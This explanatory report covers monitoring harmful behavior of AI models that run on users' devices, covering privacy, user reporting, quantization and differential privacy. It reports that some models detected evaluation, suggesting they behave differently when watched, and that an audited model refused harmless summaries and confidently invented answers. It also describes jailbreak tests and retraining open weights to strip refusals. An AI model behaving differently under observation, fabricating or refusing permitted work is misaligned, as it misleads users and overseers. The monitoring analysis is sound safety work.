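# Detecting harmful AI behavior when the model runs on users' own devices

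## What does a developer stop seeing when the model runs on the user's device?

An on-device model is an AI model that runs on the user's phone, laptop or other hardware instead of a company's servers. Such models already suggest replies to messages, summarize voice recordings and identify important notifications. In June 2026 Apple introduced two for its devices, with 3 billion and 20 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, also called weights). Google builds a small model, Gemini Nano, into Android. Anyone with a machine that has 16 gigabytes of memory can download gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and run it with no company involved.

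A model that runs on the user's device works offline and keeps the user's text private, but the developer no longer sees what people ask or what the model replies. If the model gives dangerous medical advice or helps somebody plan a fraud, nobody at the company finds out unless some other mechanism reports it. Detecting harmful behavior on users' devices means building that mechanism while preserving the privacy that local computation offers.

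### What a hosted service can see

When a model runs on the developer's servers, every request passes through the developer's machines. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for its API, which other companies' software uses to call its models. The logs may contain prompts, responses and the outputs of classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), and OpenAI normally keeps them for up to 30 days. Each request is also tied to an account and a time, so a company can connect ten harmless-looking questions from one customer, or notice that refusals dropped sharply the morning after an update. If staff learn of a new kind of failure, they can search the past month's logs for it.

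With logs of this kind, a company can count even rare events. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) describes how the company looks for signs of mental health crises in conversations and tracks the model's responses before and after deployment. IET's *OpenAI reveals data on ChatGPT users showing signs of crisis* reports that OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in about 0.07% of users in a given week, and explicit indicators of suicidal planning in the conversations of about 0.15%. With some 800 million weekly users, that comes to roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people. These figures measure distress among users, not bad answers from the model, but a company that can find these conversations can then grade the model's answers in them.

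Hosting a model does not always give the developer this much visibility. For some business customers, OpenAI keeps neither prompts nor responses after processing a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) concedes that some serious risks may appear only across several interactions, while the safety systems compatible with this arrangement had assessed each interaction alone. Apple goes further with Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle tasks too demanding for the phone. In a September 2026 privacy notice, Apple says that it cannot access the content there and may collect only limited information, such as a request's approximate size, the feature involved and how long the request took.

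Google documents that AICore, the Android component that runs Gemini Nano, keeps no record of inputs or outputs after processing them. So there is usually no log on the device for the company to request later, even from a willing user, unless the app that made the request saved one. A developer who knows only that the model is running can't answer the questions that Google researchers Gascón and Raykova (2026) raise in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*. They ask whether a translation model is falling behind new regional slang, whether an image classifier does worse in the lighting common in some places, and whether people ignore a reply feature because its suggestions are correct but socially awkward.

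### Managed fleets and open weights

How much of this a developer can recover depends on who controls the software around the model.

A managed device fleet is a set of devices whose on-device model arrives inside software that one company ships and can update. On Android, for example, AICore distributes Gemini Nano and handles its updates. The company cannot read the conversations, but it can write code that counts something on the phone and reports the count, and it can replace a faulty model. Gascón and Raykova describe such a plan for SafetyCore, an Android service that supports on-device protection against unwanted content. Google intends to collect statistics on how well its classifiers work, while the content stays on the phone. Apple may also gather aggregated trends, including trends about the content its models process, but only from people who have agreed to share Device Analytics.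 This is opt-in reporting, in which information leaves the device only after the user consents, either case by case or through a standing setting.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The developer has no measuring code on the user's device and cannot add any. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) quotes an anonymous workshop participant who called open-weight models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract." OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that determined attackers could retrain the models to bypass refusals, and that OpenAI could then neither add safeguards nor revoke access. OpenAI instead offers a web form where people can report content that violates its policies.

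The same weights can run inside or outside a managed fleet. A software company that builds gpt-oss-20b into a laptop application with automatic updates has a managed fleet, and can measure and repair what it shipped. A hobbyist who downloads the identical file is not part of any fleet. OpenAI sees neither deployment, though the software company could choose to share what it learns.

### Why testing before release does not settle the matter

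Developers could in principle make up for lost visibility by testing more thoroughly before release. Apple, for example, has in-house graders score its models' answers and uses native speakers to refine its red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behavior). Because OpenAI knew it could not intervene after release, it retrained a copy of the larger gpt-oss model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that the result stayed below its threshold for high risk. This is a sensible way to bound the worst case of misuse in those fields, but it doesn't estimate how often the unmodified model misleads users in ordinary use.

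*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gives the fullest explanation of why developers must monitor AI systems after release as well as test them beforehand. It draws on three workshops and a review of 87 papers, and gives three reasons for monitoring: to confirm that a system works reliably under real conditions, to catch unforeseen outputs, and to discover what happens when people use it in new settings. The paper notes that tests run in controlled conditions and that a model can answer the same input differently on different occasions. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in ordinary use. The paper collects problems and expert opinion but does not test any monitoring method. Its reasons apply to both hosted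 and local models, but several matter more when the model runs on a phone.

How well the model works in each language is one thing a developer can stop seeing. On exam questions professionally translated into 14 languages, gpt-oss-20b at its highest reasoning setting scored 81.2% in Spanish and 50.1% in Yoruba. The questions test knowledge rather than safety, but the gap shows that an average can hide poor results for one group of users. Apple reports human grading across 25 languages, which is a lot, but this still leaves out dialects, slang and messages that mix two languages.

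Compression can also change how safely a model behaves, though people often assume it doesn't. To fit a model onto small hardware, developers usually quantize it, which means rounding each weight to one of a few values (sixteen in the common 4-bit format). The copy is about a quarter of the original's size and nearly as capable. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) tested three models small enough for phones and laptops. Given 400 prompts designed to talk a model out of its rules, the original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% and its default 4-bit copy with 34.8%. The copy also refused more innocent requests written in the same style, so the drop doesn't show better judgment. Qwen2.5-3B became less safe in a different test, in which Kaya forced the first few words of a compliant reply. An automatic judge found that the model went on to harmful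 content in 24.2% of cases after compression, up from 18.0% before. The third model showed no significant shift, and one popular 4-bit format changed neither Llama's behavior nor Qwen's.

Three small models are too few to show how common such shifts are, but their results show that nobody can predict the direction of a shift from the number of bits. A tester therefore has to compare each build with its original. A developer that compresses its own model before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, can test exactly what it ships. Copies that strangers make with one command and post online are harder to test.

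Even a test of the right build can miss harmful behavior if it uses the wrong kind of prompt. In *QuantiBias*, Ferrara (2026) gave compressed models open-ended requests for advice in eight languages. On the study's main model, a judge model (a model that decides whether another model's output is good, bad or harmful) found an unprompted stereotype in roughly one in four answers. The same builds refused 98% of directly harmful requests and chose the unbiased option on about 97% of multiple-choice questions. In an essay for a general audience, *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, Ferrara (2026) concludes that an evaluation holds only for the build that the tester ran. But with an independent judge, the rate of stereotypes stayed roughly flat from 4-bit down to 1-bit compression, so it remains unclear whether compression caused them. The data more firmly support the conclusion that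 the short-form tests missed these stereotypes at every compression level.

A model's developer also cannot test every application that others will build on the model later. Since September 2025, Apple has let outside developers build features on its on-device language model, such as quizzes that help students prepare for an exam (Apple, 2025). These outside developers write their own instructions to the model and decide who sees its answers.

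### Three properties of a failure

A developer would like to know the field failure rate, which is the share of real uses in which the model fails in a defined way, or the share of users who encounter such a failure in a given period. How hard this rate is to obtain depends on three properties of the failure.

A tester must observe about 3N uses to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in N uses. For a failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses, that means 300,000 prompts, far more than the 400 in Kaya's test. A fleet of phones that handles 100 million requests a day would produce a thousand such failures daily, with the evidence scattered across a thousand phones.

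Users can report only the failures they notice. An awkward suggested reply is obvious, but someone who missed a meeting can't tell from the summary alone that it reverses the meeting's conclusion. Bias is even harder to notice, because each answer may seem reasonable on its own and the pattern appears only when someone compares answers across many people.

Detection methods that rely on the user's cooperation work for accidents but mostly fail for misuse, when the user wants the harmful output. Someone who has coaxed the model into writing a phishing email will not report it, and may also switch off or tamper with reporting.

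| Example | How often | Can the user notice? | Does the user want it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socially awkward reply suggestion | Probably common | Yes | No |
| Summary that reverses a point | Unknown | Only by checking the original | No |
| Stereotype in a piece of advice | Unknown in real use | Sometimes; the pattern only across users | Usually not |
| Harmful reply to a person in crisis | Probably rare | Often not at the time | Varies |
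| Working instructions for a fraud | Unknown | Yes | Yes |

### From a failure to a correction

Whatever the detection method, fixing a failure takes six steps in order: the failure occurs, someone or something recognizes it, the device or the user records it, the record leaves the device, the developer combines it with other records, and the developer corrects the model.

A phone translating a pharmacist's instructions might drop the word "not," and a patient who does not speak the pharmacist's language may not notice. Software on the phone could try to detect the error, but it would need some standard for a correct translation. Rao and colleagues write that in live use such reference answers often come late, cost too much or do not exist, and they list this among the main barriers to monitoring. Google's plan for SafetyCore has the same problem. Gascón and Raykova write that engineers will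 measure the "true positive" rate of safety classifiers without seeing any content. A phone can easily count alerts, but counting the correct ones requires someone or something to judge each alert, and Gascón and Raykova do not explain who or what does this.

Suppose the patient does find out, a day later. By then the phone may hold no record of the translation. If the app kept one, it contains medical information, and the patient still has to agree to send it. The developer cannot tell from a single report whether the error was a freak accident or a defect. Forty reports about the same pair of languages could point to a defect, provided that someone groups them. Someone then has to act, and participants in the NIST workshops complained that it is often unclear what the plan is once a monitor has flagged an anomaly. In a managed fleet, the developer can send out the correction with the next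 update. With open weights, the developer can publish a better version, but the old one keeps running wherever people have saved it.

Users notice only some errors and report only some of those, so the losses multiply. If users recognize a fifth of 10,000 mistranslations and report one in twenty of those, the developer receives 100 reports. If 150 arrive the next month, the model may have gotten worse, or users may be reporting more of the errors they notice because the company made the report button bigger.

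### Differential privacy

A record that leaves the device can expose the person it came from. Removing names is a weak defense, since an unusual failure at an unusual time may still identify the user. In 2006, Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced a stricter standard called differential privacy, which guarantees that a published result would be almost equally likely with or without any one person's data.

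Formally, let M be a procedure that takes a dataset, adds some randomness and publishes a result. Let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ only in one person's data. M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

ε (epsilon) limits how far apart the two probabilities can be. At ε = 0 they are equal, so the result reveals nothing about any individual or the data as a whole. A smaller ε means stronger privacy and usually more noise.

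Suppose a company publishes how many phones had a certain failure this week, and an insurer wants to know whether Anna's phone was one of them. The insurer starts with an estimate of 50%. If the company used ε = 0.1, no published count can raise that estimate above about 52.5%, even if the insurer already knows the truth about every other phone. At ε = 1 the limit is about 73%. At ε = 8 it is 99.97%, which offers almost no protection. The guarantee also weakens with repetition. If Anna's phone contributes to a new count every week at ε = 1, the values add up, and after a year the guarantee for the whole series is only ε = 52, so a monitoring program that runs for years has to plan for the total.

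The company can meet the standard in two ways. In central differential privacy, it adds noise once, to the combined total. This gives accurate results, but somebody has to compute the true total first, so users must either trust the company with their individual values or rely on technology that hides them. Such technology includes secure aggregation, which uses cryptography to reveal only the sum to a server, and trusted execution environments, which are sealed-off parts of a processor. In local differential privacy, each device adds noise before sending anything, for instance by sometimes giving a random answer to a yes-or-no question (randomized response). Users then don't have to trust anyone with their true values, but the total is less accurate because every device adds its own noise.

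The central form is much more accurate. If a million phones each report whether the failure occurred, at ε = 1, standard methods give a typical error of about 1.4 phones in the central form and about 960 in the local form. If the failure occurred on 100 of those phones, the central count would almost always be between 97 and 103, while the local estimate could easily be below zero.

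## Will users notice failures and report them?

Differential privacy protects a record of a failure, but a person or a program has to create that record first. The easiest way to get one is to ask the user, who was there when the failure happened and sometimes knows the right answer. But users see only their own screens, have other things to do, and often don't know that the model got something wrong.

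### Four ways to report a failure

Complaints require no special software on the device, and anyone can send one, including people who never used the product but were harmed by its output. They are also the only form of reporting the developer of an open-weight model can count on, because that developer has no code on the user's machine.

Feedback buttons, usually a thumbs up and a thumbs down, let users report a failure with one tap, but they may send only the rating. Some products then ask the user to share the conversation too, so that engineers can see the prompt and the answer. On a phone, the app has to ask while the text is still available, because a component like Android's AICore keeps no copy.

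With a standing diagnostics setting, the user agrees once and the software sends information from then on. Apple's Device Analytics works this way. The user doesn't have to notice anything, but the software has to detect failures on its own, which is hard for anything subtler than a crash.

| Form | What the user must do | What leaves the device |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Notice the failure and describe it | Whatever the user writes or attaches |
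| Feedback button | Notice the failure and tap | A rating, sometimes with a reason |
| Shared conversation | Notice the failure and agree to send the text | The prompt, the answer and often the surrounding text |
| Standing diagnostics setting | Agree once | Counts, technical data or samples, depending on the product |

All but the last of these depend on the user noticing.

### Do wrong answers look wrong?

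In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) examined how much warning comes with a wrong answer. Using an ordinary laptop and Apple's public programming interface, they audited the general language model of roughly 3 billion parameters that Apple lets outside developers build on. For comparison, they gave the same material to three open-weight models of similar size: Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and Ministral-3B.

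The audit used four sets of test items, all fixed beforehand. The first contained trivia and exam questions with known answers. The second contained 110 questions with a false premise, such as a request for a property of something that doesn't exist, and 150 answerable questions as a control. The third contained 310 harmless texts to summarize, including emails, news and technical discussions. The fourth contained trivia and math problems, and was used to test whether a signal that takes little compute could warn an app about a wrong answer. The model also stated its confidence from 0 to 100, and the audit counted 80 or above as confident.

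Apple's model confidently invented an answer to 69.1% of the 110 false-premise questions and declined or challenged the premise in the rest. Gemma invented answers to 26.4%, Llama to 12.7% and Ministral to 7.3%. The figure for Apple's model is rough because the sample is small (the 95% confidence interval runs from 60% to 77%), but the gap between it and the other models is much wider than that interval.

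The same model was too cautious with harmless texts, refusing to summarize 57 of the 310 (18.4%), while the other three models refused none. Apple offers developers a more permissive mode for such tasks, but switching it on changed the result for one text out of 304. The model is not generally bad at summarizing, since a judge model rated 86.2% of its summaries faithful to their source, the best score of the four.

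An invented answer is harder for a user to spot than a refusal. The model's confidence doesn't help, because it averaged 98.8 out of 100 and was no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Pandey and colleagues then looked for other visible clues in 3,019 short answers that the model had given with high confidence, 858 right and 2,161 wrong. They measured 15 features that a reader could notice in a single answer, including length, readability and use of hedging words, and trained a classifier to tell right answers from wrong ones using only these features.

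The usual score for such a classifier is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. This classifier reached 0.548, and a more flexible one reached 0.566. Both are slightly better than guessing, but below the 0.60 that the authors set as the minimum for a practically useful filter. The authors also write that the errors of Apple's model are harder to detect than those of the other three, but their numbers don't quite support this, because Gemma's score was lower, at 0.542.

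Users may still notice errors despite this result, because the 15 features describe only how an answer is written, not whether it is true. A pharmacist, for example, may well spot an invented dosage. Pandey and colleagues ran no study with users, and they claim only that the output itself contains no usable cue. Their grading may also exaggerate the problem somewhat. They counted a factual answer as correct only if it matched the reference answer after minor normalization, so a right answer in different words could count as wrong. Such mistakes would raise the measured error rate and make right and wrong answers look more alike to the classifier.

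The 18.4% is not the rate at which the iPhone's own summaries fail, because Apple uses a specialized add-on, called an adapter, for tasks such as summarization, and outside developers can't access it. The authors also did not record the model's build or the operating system version. Nobody can tell, therefore, whether the results came from the 3-billion-parameter model that Apple introduced in June 2026 or an older one, or check whether a later update fixed the problem. The comparison models ran on a hosted service, so the differences between models are less certain than the results for Apple's model alone.

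The audit found that an app can catch many of these errors by asking the model the same question five times and withholding the answer when the replies disagree. On 76 false-premise questions, this reduced the rate of confidently invented answers from 75.0% to 2.6%. However, it uses more battery and leaves many questions unanswered. On factual questions, the accuracy of the answers shown rose from 42.7% to 82.8%, but only 28.2% of questions got an answer. An app could instead show the answer and ask the user to check it when the replies disagree, which would direct the user's attention to the outputs that most need checking.

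### The BBC and Apple's news summaries

The errors that became famous were ones where somebody already knew the facts. In December 2024, Apple launched its AI features in the UK, including one that condenses several notifications into a single line. BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline* reports that, within days, some iPhone users saw a line under the BBC's name that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself." Mangione, the suspect in the killing of the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself. The same notification correctly summarized two other stories, about Syria and South Korea, so nothing in it showed that the first item was false. The software developer Simon Willison (2024), in a post of the same title, believed the summaries came from Apple's own 3-billion-parameter model, running on the phone.

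A similar error had apparently occurred earlier, on November 21, when a notification summarized a New York Times story about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister as "Netanyahu arrested." A ProPublica journalist posted a screenshot of it on social media, which the BBC could not verify. Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025) lists a later notification that declared Luke Littler the winner of a darts final before the match had started, and another that falsely reported that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay.

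The BBC complained in December. BBC News' *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reports that Apple did not respond until January, when it promised an update to make it clearer that AI had written the summaries. Press groups called this inadequate, and a Washington Post columnist publicized another error. Later that month, Apple switched off summaries for all news and entertainment apps. Apple could do this with a software update because the phones form a managed fleet.

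Users had been able to report a bad summary on the phone from the beginning. When the BBC covered the story in December, Apple had not disclosed how many reports it had received. Thousands of users may have already alerted it to the problem, or hardly any. A large news organization complained publicly, and journalists posted screenshots. Apple withdrew the feature more than a month after the first known screenshot, following several rounds of criticism.

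Apple's notification summaries for news apps returned in 2025 with iOS 26. heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* reports that users could now choose separately whether to enable summaries for news apps, messaging apps and everything else, and that the BBC had asked Apple not to bring the news summaries back. Testers of the preview version still found odd results, such as a summary that opened with "Cannabis smells everywhere." heise online attributes the difficulty to the model having to shorten an already short notification without access to the article. Anyone who enables the news summaries sees a warning in red, which 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps* quotes: "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information." Users can again report a bad summary.

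The warning may make people more skeptical, but they still have to detect errors themselves. The only way to be certain that a summary is accurate is to read the original, as the Pixel Envy post *Apple Intelligence News Summaries Are Back in the Fourth Beta Builds* points out, and someone who does that every time doesn't need the summary.

The BBC was unusually well placed to catch these errors. It had written the original headlines, its name appeared beside the false ones, many people received the same notifications, and its press office could draw attention to the problem. No one is in that position with private messages. If a phone garbles its summary of a text from the owner's sister, she would recognize the mistake, but she never sees the summary. The owner sees it but may not open the text until the evening. People may not notice bias even when they know all the facts of their own case,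 so the nonprofit AI Forensics had to run a bulk test to study it.

### How many failures become reports?

In the earlier example, users noticed 20% of the 10,000 mistranslations and reported 5% of those, so the developer received 100 reports, covering 1% of the errors. A better report button could help with the 1,900 errors that users noticed but didn't report. But even if users reported every error they noticed, the developer would still miss the 8,000 (80%) that they never noticed.

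Developers usually don't know the combined rate, which they need to estimate how many failures the 100 reports represent. If between 0.2% and 5% of failures lead to a report, 100 reports could mean anything from 2,000 to 50,000 failures. Reports are more useful for detecting that a new defect exists. At a combined rate of 1%, a defect that has occurred about 300 times has a 95% chance of having produced at least one report, assuming that users decide independently of one another. Someone still has to pick that report out from the others.

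Reports also distort which failures seem common. Suppose a model refuses 1,000 harmless requests and makes up 10,000 answers. Users notice every refusal but only 2% of the made-up answers, and they report 5% of what they notice. The developer gets 50 reports about refusals and 10 about made-up answers, although made-up answers are ten times as frequent. The developer would naturally respond by making the model less cautious. Pandey and colleagues argue that, for a model like the one in the audit, this would produce even more made-up answers.

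Feedback rates are low. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, analyzed how 372 software developers at Google used an internal coding assistant over nine weeks. The developers clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on roughly 200 of about 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. They gave at least one rating in 2% of conversations. These were professionals who used the tool regularly, and Google had an interest in their opinion. An automatic analysis of what they typed next found negative sentiment in about 7% of turns, far more than the share they rated. Such an analysis could in principle run on a phone too. But as Nam and colleagues point out, it measures what users think of an answer, and a user may be happy with one that is subtly wrong.

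The 0.6% doesn't show what share of bad answers people report, because nobody counted the bad answers. Data from an older chatbot allow a rough estimate. Meta put BlenderBot 3 online for the public in 2022, and *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) analyzes the conversations of users who agreed to share them. About 31% of users gave at least one rating, but users gave a thumbs down to only 2.2% of the bot's messages, and to 0.1% for being inappropriate. Paid reviewers then judged a sample of 6,207 unrated messages and found 17.5% of them bad.

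Out of 1,000 messages, about 22 got a thumbs down and about 952 got no rating, and about 167 of those 952 were bad. Even if every thumbs down was deserved, users flagged at most 12% of the bad messages. In an earlier evaluation, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), reviewers agreed with 79% of users' dislikes. If the same held here, users flagged about 9% of the bad messages. They would probably flag a smaller share of bad translations or summaries on a phone, because these users had come to try out an experimental chatbot and most of their complaints were about nonsensical or off-topic replies, which anyone can recognize.

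Medicine has dealt with the same problem for much longer. After a drug goes on sale, regulators rely heavily on doctors and others to report suspected side effects. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites a review of 37 studies from 12 countries in which a median of 94% of reactions went unreported. Severe reactions can also go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening condition in which the skin detaches. Clinicians had reported 4% of them to the national monitoring program.

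Reporting rates also vary too much for a standard multiplier to correct the totals. At one Australian center, staff reported 71.6% of patients with severe skin reactions to drugs. In an Australian group of 80 patients with anaphylaxis (a sudden, dangerous allergic reaction), the figure was 47.5%. Researchers know these rates only because they could compare the reports with a more complete count from hospital records. Without such a count, trends are hard to interpret. Between 1998 and 2005, the number of serious drug reactions reported to the US Food and Drug Administration rose 2.6-fold, four times as fast as the number of outpatient prescriptions. Nobody can tell from the reports alone how much of that rise was additional harm and how much was more diligent reporting.

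### When only some users take part

A standing diagnostics setting could supply the second count, since it doesn't depend on users noticing failures or making an effort to report them. But only some people agree to it, and they may differ from those who don't.

The share of users who agree to send diagnostic data can be high. Windows Central's *71 percent of Windows 10 Creators Update users share 'full' diagnostics* reports Microsoft's 2017 finding that 71% of people using a new version of Windows 10 had chosen to send "full" diagnostic data. The only alternative was to send "basic" data, so the figure probably overstates how many would agree if they could refuse entirely. Apple lets people choose whether to share diagnostic and usage data with the makers of their apps. Apple's *App Store Opt-in* describes a daily report that shows developers what percentage of first-time downloaders have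 agreed, so developers can at least learn how large a group is missing from their data.

Knowing its size makes it possible to calculate how far off the measured rate could be. Let s be the share of all uses that take place on participating devices, and let r be the failure rate on those devices. Let x be the failure rate on all other devices, which nobody has measured. Then

overall failure rate = s·r + (1 − s)·x.

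The failure rate on non-participating devices, x, is unknown but must be between 0 and 1. If s is the share of uses on participating devices and r is the failure rate among those uses, the overall failure rate must be between s·r and s·r + (1 − s). For example, if 30% of uses are on participating devices and 0.5% of those uses fail, the overall rate is between 0.15% (0.3 × 0.5%) and 70.15% (0.15% + 70%).

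The gap between the limits is always 1 − s, and more data doesn't reduce it. A sample of 300 million participating phones leaves the same 70-point gap as a sample of 3,000, as long as both represent 30% of use. At Microsoft's 71%, the gap would still be 29 points if participants used their computers as much as everyone else.

It is implausible that the model fails every time on the phones of people who declined, but to get a narrower range, the developer has to assume something about their failure rate. If it is between a third of the participants' rate and three times that rate, the overall rate in this example lies between about 0.27% and 1.2%. If the two rates could differ by a factor of ten in either direction, the range widens to between about 0.19% and 3.7%. The developer can't tell from the participating phones' data which factor is right.

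Developers can correct some of the difference. Suppose 90% of a translation app's use is in a major language, where it fails 0.3% of the time, and 10% is in a minor one, where it fails 3% of the time. The true overall failure rate is 0.57%. If a third of the major-language use but only 3% of the minor-language use is on participating devices, the failure rate in the raw data is about 0.33%. A developer who knows how much each language is used can weight the two groups by their share of total use and recover the true rate. This works as long as participants resemble nonparticipants within each language. They may differ if, for example, people with older phones or people who discuss sensitive matters are less willing to share data.

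Such a correction is unlikely to work for deliberate misuse. People who misuse a model probably won't participate, and their failure rate (how often the model gives them what it should refuse) could be hundreds of times that of participants. The developer can then defend little more than the lower limit, s·r, and even that assumes the reports are genuine, which may not be true if people organize to submit false ones.

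### Why the developer has to ask

A company could avoid these gaps by collecting failure statistics from everyone, but in the European Union it would generally need users' consent. Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, the law behind cookie banners, requires informed consent before anyone stores or reads information on a user's device. The exceptions are for what is needed to transmit a communication or strictly necessary to provide a service the user has explicitly requested. A translation app can translate without sending failure statistics to its maker, so a developer should expect to need consent for them.

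The rule protects the device as well as the data on it, and it applies even when the information is not personal. Removing names or adding enough noise to hide any individual therefore doesn't by itself remove the need to ask. Supervisory authorities interpret the rule broadly. If the information concerns an identifiable person, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also governs what the company may do with it.

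The EU is revising these rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would move the rules for personal data on devices into the GDPR as new Articles 88a and 88b. Article 5(3) would remain for non-personal data, according to *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* by the law firm Kennedys. The firm expects the boundary to be especially hard to draw for pseudonymous identifiers, because whether they reveal who someone is depends on context. For failure reports, the split could oddly have left an anonymous count under the old consent rule while putting a record about an identifiable user under the new one. The digital-rights network EDRi (2026) opposes the split and wants a single rule for access to devices, whether or not the information is personal, so that the protection applies before anyone reads anything and nobody has to argue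 about the boundary.

Member state governments agreed on their own version on October 21, 2026, and announced it in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, this version deletes both new articles. It contains a closed list of six purposes for which cookies need no consent, including certain audience and advertising measurements, and it requires websites to wait at least four months after a refusal before asking again. A developer who wanted to count model failures without consent would therefore have to show that this fits one of the six purposes.

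None of this is law yet, so the existing Article 5(3) still applies. The European Parliament has to adopt its own position before the two sides can negotiate. *Digital Omnibus*, from the business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported in early December 2026 that talks inside Parliament had paused because of a dispute within its largest group, the European People's Party.

### What a full report gives away

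How many users agree to report failures will depend partly on what they have to disclose. A count can require as little as a single yes or no from each phone, such as whether it produced a bad summary that week. A full report contains the text itself, which would reveal the user's symptoms and perhaps medication if the model was answering a medical question. If it was writing a summary, the report would reveal the material being summarized, most of which other people wrote.

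Suppose a phone summarizes twelve messages from a family chat as "Maria's biopsy came back positive," when Maria had written that it came back negative and that she felt positive about it. The user notices and presses the report button. An engineer needs Maria's message, and possibly the ones before it, to understand the error. If the app attaches all twelve, the company receives other people's messages, including Maria's medical results, with only the user's consent. WhatsApp already works somewhat like this. When someone reports a contact, the app sends the company recent messages from that chat. An app can reduce the exposure by showing the user exactly what it will send and letting them delete parts, though they may not know what Maria would consider private.

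A report that includes the messages lets the engineer run them through the model again and see whether the error recurs. It can also reveal a type of failure nobody had thought of, which a counter can't do because someone has to define beforehand what it counts. A counter that recorded "one report, English, family chat" would have protected Maria's privacy, but the engineer couldn't have told a reversed diagnosis from a clumsy phrase.

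Some useful details reveal little about the user. The model's build number, the operating system version and the language are usually the same for many people, and they let a developer tell whether complaints began with a particular update. Pandey and colleagues left the first two out of their records, so their audit can't show this for Apple's model. A report could include these details by default and make sending the text a separate choice, since users who would never send a family chat might still agree to send a build number.

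## What can be learned if every phone adds noise to its answer?

A yes-or-no answer reveals much less than a family chat but can still be sensitive. If the question is whether the model mishandled a conversation about suicide today, a yes reveals that the owner had one. Under local differential privacy, each phone randomizes its answer before sending it. A single yes then proves little about the owner, but the developer can still estimate how many phones had the failure.

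### Randomized response

Survey researchers developed randomized response in the 1960s for questions that people might not answer honestly. *RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014) explains it with a question about membership in the Communist party. The respondent secretly flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands on tails. If it lands on heads, the respondent flips again and answers yes or no based on the second flip. On average a quarter of the answers are false, so anyone who said yes can claim that the answer came from the coin flip.

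A phone can do the same with a biased coin. To the question "Did the model fail in this way today?" it sends the true answer with probability

p = e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

and the opposite answer otherwise. At ε = 1, p is about 0.731, so the phone sends a false answer about 27% of the time. This satisfies the definition of differential privacy, because a yes is exactly p/(1 − p) = e^ε times as likely from a phone with the failure as from one without it. The same ratio holds for a no, in the other direction.

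The developer then has to correct the total. Let f be the share of phones that really had the failure, and y the share that reported yes. Some of the yeses are true answers from phones with the failure, and the others are false answers from phones without it. On average,

y = f·p + (1 − f)(1 − p) = (1 − p) + f(2p − 1).

Solving for f gives the estimator

f̂ = (y − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1).

Suppose a million phones answer and 10,000 of them had the failure. At ε = 1, about 7,311 of those 10,000 report it, and so do about 266,252 of the other 990,000. The developer receives 273,563 yeses, subtracts the 268,941 that would be expected if no phone had failed, divides by 0.462, and gets about 10,000. About 97% of the yeses are false, so someone who intercepts a yes from Anna's phone should raise the probability that it had the failure from 1% to only 2.7%.

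In practice the coins never land exactly as expected. Each report has a variance of p(1 − p), whatever the truth, so y has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n) when n phones answer. Dividing by 2p − 1 magnifies the error:

standard deviation of f̂ = √(p(1 − p)) / ((2p − 1)√n) = e^(ε/2) / ((e^ε − 1)√n).

At ε = 1 this is about 0.96/√n, which gives the typical error of 960 phones in a million. The 10,000 failures here are about ten times that error, so they are easy to detect.

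A better way of adding noise on the phone would not help much. Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019) note in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* that, for estimating a single yes-or-no rate, no such method can reduce the error of randomized response by more than a constant factor. Only central noise, added once to the total, does much better.

### How many phones does it take?

A cautious developer might act only on estimates at least three standard deviations above the expected value, which noise alone produces about once in 740 attempts.

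If a failure affects 1 user in 10,000 on a given day, the developer needs n = (3 × 0.96 / 0.0001)², or about 830 million phones, for three standard deviations to equal 0.0001. Without noise, 30,000 phones would give a 95% chance of at least one case. Apple's *Learning with Privacy at Scale* (2017) reports that the company's own system for collecting noisy statistics reached hundreds of millions of users, so even one of the world's largest fleets might be too small. With 830 million phones, the estimate would clear the threshold only half the time. Catching the failure 95% of the time would take about 2 billion phones.

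Suppose a summarizer normally fails for 1% of users a day, and after an update the rate rises to 1.2%. Detecting this increase of 0.2 percentage points takes (3 × 0.96 / 0.002)², or about 2 million phones. The increase is 20 times as large as the rate in the previous example, so the developer needs 400 times fewer phones. This assumes that the developer knows the old rate precisely, for instance from months of data. If the developer instead compared two equally noisy days, it would need about 4 million phones on each.

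A larger ε reduces these numbers. The table counts only the error that the noise causes.

| ε | Chance that a phone sends the true answer | Phones needed to see a failure affecting 1 in 10,000 | Phones needed to see a known rate move by 0.2 points |
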